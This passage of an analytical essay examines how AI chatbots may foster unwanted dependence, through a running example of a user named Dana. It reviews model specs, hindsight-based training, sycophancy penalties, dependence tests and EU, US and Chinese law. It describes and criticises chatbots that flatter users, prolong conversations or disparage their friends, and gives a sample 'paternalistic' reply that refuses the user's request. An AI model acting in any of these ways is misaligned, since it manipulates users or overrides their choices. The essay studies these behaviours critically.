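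*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the Spec's most relevant passage, which warns against two errors. The first is following only the user's literal words, or seeking immediate approval, which makes a model least useful where people need it most. The second is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgment with the model's. The Spec gives the example of an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user think again, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads this as telling the model to warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

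OpenAI doesn't let its models choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good, mainly because the company doesn't want that much power. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to make that choice based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality very broadly.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Present instruction | Normally decides, once the user has had a chance to think | Carries great weight in matters within the user's own life |
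| Considered wish | The model can help the user work it out, but can't act on a guess as if it were a decision | Determines which kinds of reliance are acceptable |
| Long-term interest | Can be a reason to raise a concern | Carries weight, but Claude should avoid paternalism |

The two companies would probably handle most cases alike. They differ more when a user has said nothing about relying on the model. Anthropic then asks Claude to consider whether the user would endorse the reliance, and to avoid fostering it if they wouldn't. This instruction resembles a limit on influence.

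Dana's case is different because she has told the chatbot what she wants. Her request on a calm Saturday morning was a real decision, so a rule against acting on predictions doesn't settle what the chatbot should do when she asks for the opposite on Tuesday night. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so are little help with difficult cases. A worked example in which a user's calm request conflicts with a later one would be more useful.

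### Memory and tone

The new Spec has a section on context, meaning what the model knows from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, describes several of its rules:

- A request made in one situation is not a standing preference unless the user says it is.
- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level of authority.
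- The model should not use stored information just because it has it. It should consider whether the information is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

If Dana says "Don't keep me up tonight, I have an early meeting", the chatbot should apply that request only to that night. If she says "I want to spend fewer evenings chatting with you", she plainly means it to last. If she only sighs about another late night, the chatbot might infer that she wants to cut down, and it could ask her, but it shouldn't use that inference to override what she asks for.

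These rules do more for people who state their wishes than for people who never think to do so. The company could therefore ask every regular user once, on a settings page or in a survey, whether they want help using the chatbot less.

An assistant that stores users' wishes can also reveal them to the wrong people. In the Spec's example, a woman tells the model she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Similarly, if Dana asks for help writing to a friend, the draft shouldn't mention that she has been confiding in a chatbot instead.

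The Spec also drops most of its detailed guidance on style, and KIberblick reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. That works well for someone who wants shorter answers but is riskier with warmth, because a user can enjoy a warm manner and dislike the attachment that comes with it. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people who used warm versions were sadder to lose access. If the chatbot learned its tone from what keeps Dana talking, it would probably become warmer, so it would be better to let her choose the tone at a calm moment.

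Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, as both companies acknowledge. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents, using prompts designed to bring out each behaviour and other models to judge the answers. It found consistency gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by giving a user unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement. Those models are now old, but developers can repeat the method on new ones.

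### Feedback after the consequences

Ordinary RLHF asks people to rate an answer before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. The model answers a user's message.
2. A simulation predicts what might happen to the user next.
3. A rater sees this outcome as well as the answer, and then gives feedback.
4. Training makes answers with better feedback more likely.

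In symbols, the model aims for a high value of

$$r_{\text{hindsight}}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P(o \mid x, y)}\big[r(x, y, o)\big]$$

where $x$ is the message, $y$ is the answer, $o$ is a simulated outcome, and $r$ is the rater's score after seeing all three. The expectation averages over the outcomes that the simulation considers possible.

Suppose a friend cancels on Dana. The chatbot could reply, "You deserve better than friends who cancel", or, "That's disappointing. Could something be going on with her?" The scores below are invented:

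| | Flattering reply | Curious reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score straight away | 8 | 7 |
| Chance that Dana and her friend fall out | 60% | 10% |
| Score if they fall out | 3 | 3 |
| Score if they don't | 8 | 7 |
| Average score in hindsight | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6 |

Immediate ratings would train the chatbot to flatter her, while hindsight ratings would favour the curious reply.

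*RLHS* reports simulations in three tasks where an AI acted as a consultant, along with experiments on people. Its method left users significantly better off than ordinary RLHF based on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another. The results are encouraging for advice with fairly clear consequences, but a friendship that fades over six months is much harder to simulate. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss causes that interact over a long period.

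A company could instead wait six months and ask Dana herself. That would avoid simulation errors, but by then the chatbot might have changed what she approves of. Carroll and colleagues' "final reward" has the same weakness. Simulated hindsight partly avoids this problem because the rater learns about the outcome without living through the change.

The rater may not share Dana's values. If the simulation ends with her phoning nobody and feeling content, some raters will give it full marks. The rater should also see any wish she stated at the start, such as staying close to her friends.

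### Penalties for flattery

A developer can also subtract points from the reward when the model agrees with something false. In the earlier example based on Shapira and colleagues' formula, training with $\beta = 1$ raised agreement with a false belief from 30% to 54%. A one-point penalty would cancel the reward model's one-point preference for agreement and keep the rate at 30%, and a two-point penalty would lower it to 14%.

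However, the developer needs to know when the user is wrong. Suppose the penalty applies to all agreement, and the untrained model agrees with correct users 90% of the time. With the same one-point advantage for agreement, training gives these results:

| Penalty on all agreement | Agrees with a false belief | Contradicts a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 4% |
| 1 point | 30% | 10% |
| 2 points | 14% | 23% |

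The two-point penalty makes the model less sycophantic, but it now contradicts nearly a quarter of the people who are right.

The penalty is also hard to apply to Dana's conversations, which are mostly about feelings and quarrels and often have no factual answer to check. A developer could have the model judge the same quarrel twice, once as Dana tells it and once as her friend would tell it. If the model sides with whoever is speaking, it is flattering them. The penalty could then depend on how far the two verdicts differ, so the model could still agree with Dana when she has the better case.

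### Testing whether an assistant seeks dependence

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance, alongside tests on mental health. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update cut responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own standard. But the figure measures only the model's replies, so we can't tell from it whether anyone became less reliant on ChatGPT. Even if every reply is faultless, a user may still turn to ChatGPT forty times a month instead of phoning someone.

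Four simple tests would help a developer look for the behaviour Dana has reason to fear:

- **Leaving.** The user says goodnight. Count how often the assistant asks a new question, says it will miss them or hints at something interesting still to come.
- **Other people.** The user mentions that a friend is free to talk. Check whether the assistant encourages the call, ignores it or finds fault with the friend.
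- **A stored wish.** Send the same message with and without a record that the user wants to chat less. The assistant should take the wish into account without becoming colder in general.
- **A dependent user.** Repeat the tests with a profile that suggests loneliness or heavy use. Attempts to prolong the conversation should not become more common.

The last result needs to be reported separately. Suppose an assistant tries to stop 4% of ordinary users from leaving, but 30% of very lonely users. If very lonely users make up 2% of the total, the average is about 4.5%, close to the rate for ordinary users. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, average scores obscured the chatbots' worst behaviour in the same way.

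If another model judges the responses, people should check a sample of its verdicts, since a model biased toward flattery may rate it as kindness. Tests like these are quick enough to run before every release, but finding out what users come to want still requires a trial with people.

### Reminders, prompts and limits

OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The example in its announcement is a pop-up that tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether it is a good time for a break. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

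The announcement includes no evidence that the reminders work. They could help someone who has lost track of time, but a reminder triggered by a long session would miss Dana if she chats for 20 minutes on most evenings. Also, neither button is plainly labeled "Stop for tonight". On the video platform that Luo and colleagues studied, bedtime reminders increased late-night use because the algorithm learned from them what people liked. A plain pop-up has less of that risk, but that result is a good reason to measure the effects of reminders before counting them as a safeguard.

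Prompts to contact a friend fit Dana's wish better, but even less evidence supports them. The month-long chatbot trials didn't test them. A prompt could remind her of something she wants to do, but it could also feel like a brush-off, particularly to someone whose friends rarely answer.

Askell and colleagues worry that if developers train a model always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when that doesn't serve the person, it may learn to put protecting itself first more generally. Training a model to mention friends in every sad conversation could have the same effect. It would be better if the model gave this reminder based on whether the user asked for it and whether anyone is likely to be awake.

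The best evidence is for limits that users set themselves, although it comes from phones. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16%, but most people couldn't lift them immediately, so a limit that users can dismiss with one tap may do less. Locking a chatbot could also do more harm than locking Instagram, because it may cut users off while they are telling it something painful. The lock should warn users beforehand, let them finish a thought and leave them a way to reach emergency help.

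A company could compare these features by randomly assigning them to users who have asked for help cutting down. It should count the evenings they spend chatting, ask about their calls to friends, and ask some weeks later whether they are glad they had the feature. If chats fall but calls don't rise, the feature has freed Dana's evenings without doing much about her complaint.

### Midnight on a Tuesday

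Three weeks ago, on a Saturday morning, Dana told her chatbot, "I want to spend fewer evenings chatting with you and more with my friends. Please help me with that." She didn't set a lock. At midnight on Tuesday, she writes, "Awful day. Can we just talk?"

A compliant chatbot might answer, "Of course! I'm here for as long as you need me. Tell me everything." It does what she asks but adds an open-ended invitation she didn't ask for. It also treats her request from Saturday as if it no longer applied.

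A paternalistic chatbot might answer, "You asked me to help you cut down, and I don't think this is what you really want. Let's leave it there. Try some slow breathing, and call a friend tomorrow." This reply treats her request for help as permission to refuse her, which she never gave. The chatbot also doesn't know yet what happened today.

A respectful reply would be, "I'm sorry it was an awful day. You asked me to help you spend fewer evenings here, so I'll mention that once. Do you want to talk now, or shall we write a quick message to send a friend in the morning and stop for tonight? Either is fine."

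| Reply | What it assumes about Saturday's request | What it assumes about tonight's |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | It no longer counts | It settles the matter, and more chat is welcome |
| Paternalistic | It was permission to refuse | It is a lapse, so it doesn't count |
| Respectful | It is still a reason, and she wants to hear it | It is hers to decide once she has heard the reason |

Because it is midnight, the respectful reply doesn't suggest phoning anyone. A chatbot that followed the user's request mechanically might tell her to wake a friend over a bad day at work.

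Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends raising a concern in proportion to the stakes and to how receptive the user is likely to be. Dana asked for help with these evenings, which makes a reminder more welcome than unsolicited advice. Without that request, the chatbot might say nothing, since one late chat matters little and she is in no mood for advice. Forethought also advises stating a disagreement without lecturing and then helping anyway, because the decision is the user's.

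Suppose Dana writes back, "I just want to talk." The chatbot should talk to her properly, without sounding disappointed or mentioning the goal again that night. If she says her manager humiliated her in a meeting, it can ask what happened and sympathise. It shouldn't declare the manager a bully after hearing one side, or tell her nobody else would understand. If a friend of hers used to work with the same manager, it could mention that the friend might have useful advice.

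After 25 minutes, she writes, "I should sleep." A chatbot trained to prolong conversations might answer, "Before you go, what do you think your manager meant by that?" The respectful answer is "Good night. I hope tomorrow is easier."

She might instead have said, "Stop bringing that up. I don't want the reminders any more." The chatbot should then drop the subject for the night and ask her once, the next day, whether to delete the goal. If her first message had suggested that she was in danger, the chatbot should have left out the reminder and helped her get support at once, because she had asked for reminders with ordinary bad days in mind.

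Even when the respectful reply works, being reminded of a broken resolution can hurt on a bad night, and after a dozen reminders Dana may stop reading them. So the chatbot shouldn't repeat the same line indefinitely. After a month, the app could show her on a weekend morning that she chatted on 18 evenings, compared with 20 the month before, and ask whether she wants to keep the goal, drop it or try a lock.

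## Legal limits on products that work against their users' wishes

A company that stops prompting Dana to come back every evening may lose her to a competitor that continues. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. Voluntary rules are then hard to sustain, because companies profit by breaking them.

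Suppose two companion apps each decide whether to send nightly prompts to users who have said they want to cut down. These are invented monthly profits, in millions, for one of the apps:

| | Rival holds back | Rival sends prompts |
|---|---|---|
| App holds back | 10 | 5 |
| App sends prompts | 13 | 7 |

The app earns more by sending prompts, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore send them and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if neither did. An expected fine of 4 would reduce the earnings from sending prompts, shown in the bottom row, to 9 and 3, so the app would earn more by holding back in both cases. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the actual fine has to be 40 to make the expected fine 4.

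A law can do this for Dana only if it covers what she objects to. Most of the relevant laws forbid deception or harm, and she may have suffered neither.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

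As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, a system breaks the rule only if it meets three conditions:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion.** The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
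- **Significant harm.** The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. This matters for chatbots because training on users' ratings can teach them to flatter or manipulate people without any engineer planning it.

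The harm condition excludes far more. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists systems that the guidelines describe as unlikely to cause significant harm. These include companionship systems designed to make users more engaged, provided they aren't manipulative or deceptive, and systems that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices, such as giving up smoking.

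The ban protects people's preferences about how their preferences change. In the smoking example, a smoker may want to quit but want to be persuaded openly, and hidden steering would violate that wish even if it worked. The guidelines would probably permit the system because the smoker ends up healthier.

### Changed behaviour and changed preferences

Franklin and others criticised the draft Act in 2022 for overlooking changes in preference. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) develops the objection, arguing that the Act's focus on behaviour may let AI systems influence what people want as long as people don't change their behaviour straight away.

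Suppose six weeks of conversations with the chatbot made phone calls seem like a chore to Dana. When she opens it in week seven, she knows what it is and what she will get. It would be hard to show that anything impaired her decision that evening, because the influence had already changed the preference behind it.

The Act already covers effects on behaviour, so it may cover a changed preference once it changes what someone does, and arguably the change matters little before then. But a regulator would still have to trace an ordinary, well-informed choice back through weeks of conversations that each looked harmless.

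*Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes banning systems that "purposefully and materially" distort people's preferences. The amendment would address the timing problem, but someone would have to choose the baseline for judging what counts as distortion. If courts read "purposefully" strictly, the amendment would also miss the unplanned manipulation that the present ban can reach. And because the proposal doesn't make the user's own view decisive, a change she welcomes could be treated the same as one she rejects.

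Franklin and colleagues mention a more practical idea, adapted from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "sludge audits". An auditor would list the ways a product changes people's behaviour and preferences, then remove those that conflict with how people want their preferences to change. A law could require such an audit without defining every kind of distortion in advance, though the auditor would have to ask users which mechanisms they accept.

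### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, already forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Regulators call such designs dark patterns. Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the EU's older consumer and data protection laws already cover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

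Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. Dana could use it to escape a feed tailored to her weakness for gossip. But a feed without profiling isn't tailored to what she wishes she watched either, so it won't pick out more science for her.

The DSA's strongest tools are Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take effective measures against them. The Commission has used these duties against addictive design in a series of preliminary findings, which a company can contest before any final decision:

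- In February 2026 it found that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, could push people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".
- In July it turned to Meta. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported its demands.
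- On 6 November it found that TikTok had failed to deal with "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image.

The November case comes closest to protecting a user's stated wish. According to *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes »* (Loupia, 2026), TikTok may still recommend weight-loss videos after a user presses "Not interested" under one.

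Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's risk report and found that its evidence doesn't show whether its safeguards work. TikTok tries to break up runs of similar videos that each comply with its rules, but it doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support its estimate of the remaining risk, it cites removals of videos that break its rules, which don't measure repetition among the videos it permits. It also reports how many people use its tools rather than whether the tools change what they see.

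A better measure would compare how many similar videos people see in the week before and the week after they press "Not interested". The Commission's case would still depend on risks to mental health, so if Dana rejected celebrity gossip and TikTok kept showing it, she would have a much weaker claim under Articles 34 and 35, even though TikTok had ignored her choice in the same way.

### An off switch for adults

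The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. For the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to any consumer-facing business with an online interface. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". EU consumer law protects such decisions from distortion, so a company could break the law by keeping people in an app even if they buy nothing.

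Article 17 would require companies to let adults disable addictive features, meaning those designed to encourage compulsive use or that companies could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, draws on press reports of a draft and adds that the AI provision targets systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people interacting.

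Of all these rules, Article 17 comes closest to protecting what users want to want. Dana could turn off a streak because she dislikes wanting to maintain it, without having to show that it had deceived or harmed her. But the switch records only her choice about the feature and not her reason, which could be as unrelated to her wants as turning off autoplay to save battery.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in, though the respondents weren't a random sample. People's reluctance to change defaults supports her concern.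 For example, if 200,000 of an app's million users didn't want its nightly prompts, and 0.72% of all users turned them off, the same rate at which people turned on Meta's setting for hiding like counts, the off switch would help at most 7,200 of the 200,000.

The Commission's estimates of the benefits also depend on what people want, because an hour of scrolling is a loss only if the person would rather have spent it differently. According to Eastmoney, the Commission expects the whole Act to prevent €13.7 billion in losses a year, including the value of lost time, while compliance would cost businesses about €678 million a year.

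### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have started to regulate companion chatbots directly:

| Rule | Stage | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Tell users at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation, that they aren't talking to a human; have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise; have a suicide-prevention procedure; remind known minors to take a break every three hours, and keep sexually explicit material from them |
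| China's rules on human-like AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | Don't aim to replace social contact or induce dependence; watch for signs of dependence and respond; show a reminder after two hours of continuous use; let people leave easily |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways likely to create emotional dependence; limit the use of earlier conversations |

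The two American laws mainly address deception and acute harm. They matter for people in danger, and California also lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But Dana already knows that she is talking to software, and her chats are too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. An earlier version of the California bill would have required steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which is closer to what Dana fears, but legislators removed that requirement.

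China's draft resembles a limit on influence because it forbids companies from making dependence a design goal. Its rule on leaving would also stop a chatbot from pressing a user to stay after they say goodnight. However, the regulator and the provider decide what counts as dependence, whether or not the user minds it. The provider also has to monitor users' emotions to detect dependence, and many users would dislike that monitoring more than an occasional prompt.

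The KIDS Act proposal covers both general and companion chatbots if minors can use them. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the proposal doesn't expressly address training, although training can produce the warmth and agreement that make a chatbot feel like a friend.

Its limit on memory could also work against a young user's own wishes. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it, except where safety required it. This would make it harder for the chatbot to feel like someone who knows the child. But if a 16-year-old asked on Saturday for help spending fewer evenings chatting, the chatbot might have to forget the request by Tuesday. An exception for limits that users set on themselves would solve this.

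### Juries and addictive design

American courts have moved faster than legislators on social media. In a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, a young woman known as K.G.M. argued that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child through features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on the apps' design because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

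In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about children's safety. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

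The Los Angeles case was a test case for many similar claims. It puts pressure on companies to settle or redesign their products, but it doesn't bind other juries. It also concerned a child and serious psychological harm. A healthy adult who merely disliked what she had come to want would have far less evidence of harm to show a jury.

### The case against regulation

Critics argue that much of this law is unnecessary. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU rules already address the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The German government also objected to the draft, preferring to amend existing consumer directives. Several laws do already restrict dark patterns, but none clearly gives an adult the right to switch off a feature just because she doesn't like what it makes her want.

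Vagueness is a more serious problem. Roeingh points out that a child may return to a companion, confide in it and find comfort without obvious harm, and that the same design can affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A provider has to predict before release when attachment will turn into dependence, although researchers haven't agreed on what dependence is. A cautious company facing large fines might make its chatbot cold to everyone, including people who have nobody else to talk to. Bans on specific conduct, such as faking a notification, are much easier to follow.

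Adults are also entitled to enjoy things that regulators think are a waste of time. Many people love their feeds, and some are glad to have a chatbot to confide in. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that people enjoy engaging services, but argues that this doesn't mean they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them longer than they intended. This is a good argument for giving people a choice, but a weaker one for banning a feature that most users would keep after thinking it over.

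In the United States, free-speech law limits how governments can regulate platforms' feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression that the Constitution protects. It did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, "giving them the content they appear to want". A law aimed at engagement optimisation may therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that prescribes which content is worthwhile. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors stand but blocked a rule about displaying like counts. Restrictions for adults would probably be harder to defend in court.

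Proving an unwanted preference may be the hardest problem. A claimant in an American civil case usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. If a share $p_1$ of people develop a problem with a design, and $p_0$ would develop it with the alternative, the chance that the design caused it in any one of those affected is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

provided the design never prevents the problem in anyone. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 25% of people with warm AIs and 21% with cold ones came to want the AI more while liking it less, so the chance that warmth caused any one person's case is (25 − 21) / 25, or 16%. Each of these people would probably lose in court. Yet among a million users, warmth would add about 43,000 cases, and people in this group may not even reject the change.

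Regulators can act on such averages when individual claimants can't. They can require companies to run trials before a major release and ask participants whether they wish they didn't want the product. An off switch also avoids the problem, because users don't have to prove anything to use it.

### Dana's chatbot under two of the rules

The AI Act's ban would probably not reach Dana's chatbot:

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Dana's chatbot |
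|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful if it is only kind and quick; stronger if it flatters her or finds fault with her friends to keep her |
| Materially distorted behaviour | Possible, if she believes it understands her in a way it doesn't and chooses it for that reason |
| Significant harm | Unlikely, since she isn't in crisis and could probably stop |

A regulator would have a better case if the chatbot had persuaded a severely lonely user to cut off everyone who might help. Dana's objection to her new preference wouldn't make up for the lack of harm.

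If enacted as proposed, Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would cover part of her complaint. The company would probably have to let her switch off streaks and messages saying that the chatbot misses her, even if they hadn't harmed her. Article 29 would forbid companies to undermine these rules through interface design, so the company couldn't easily bring the same messages back as "wellbeing check-ins".

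It is much less clear whether she could switch off the quick, kind replies that drew her in. The company could argue that a good chatbot replies this way, and it would often be right. A sensible regulator would require the company to offer a plainer style as a setting and let her keep the warm one if she prefers it.
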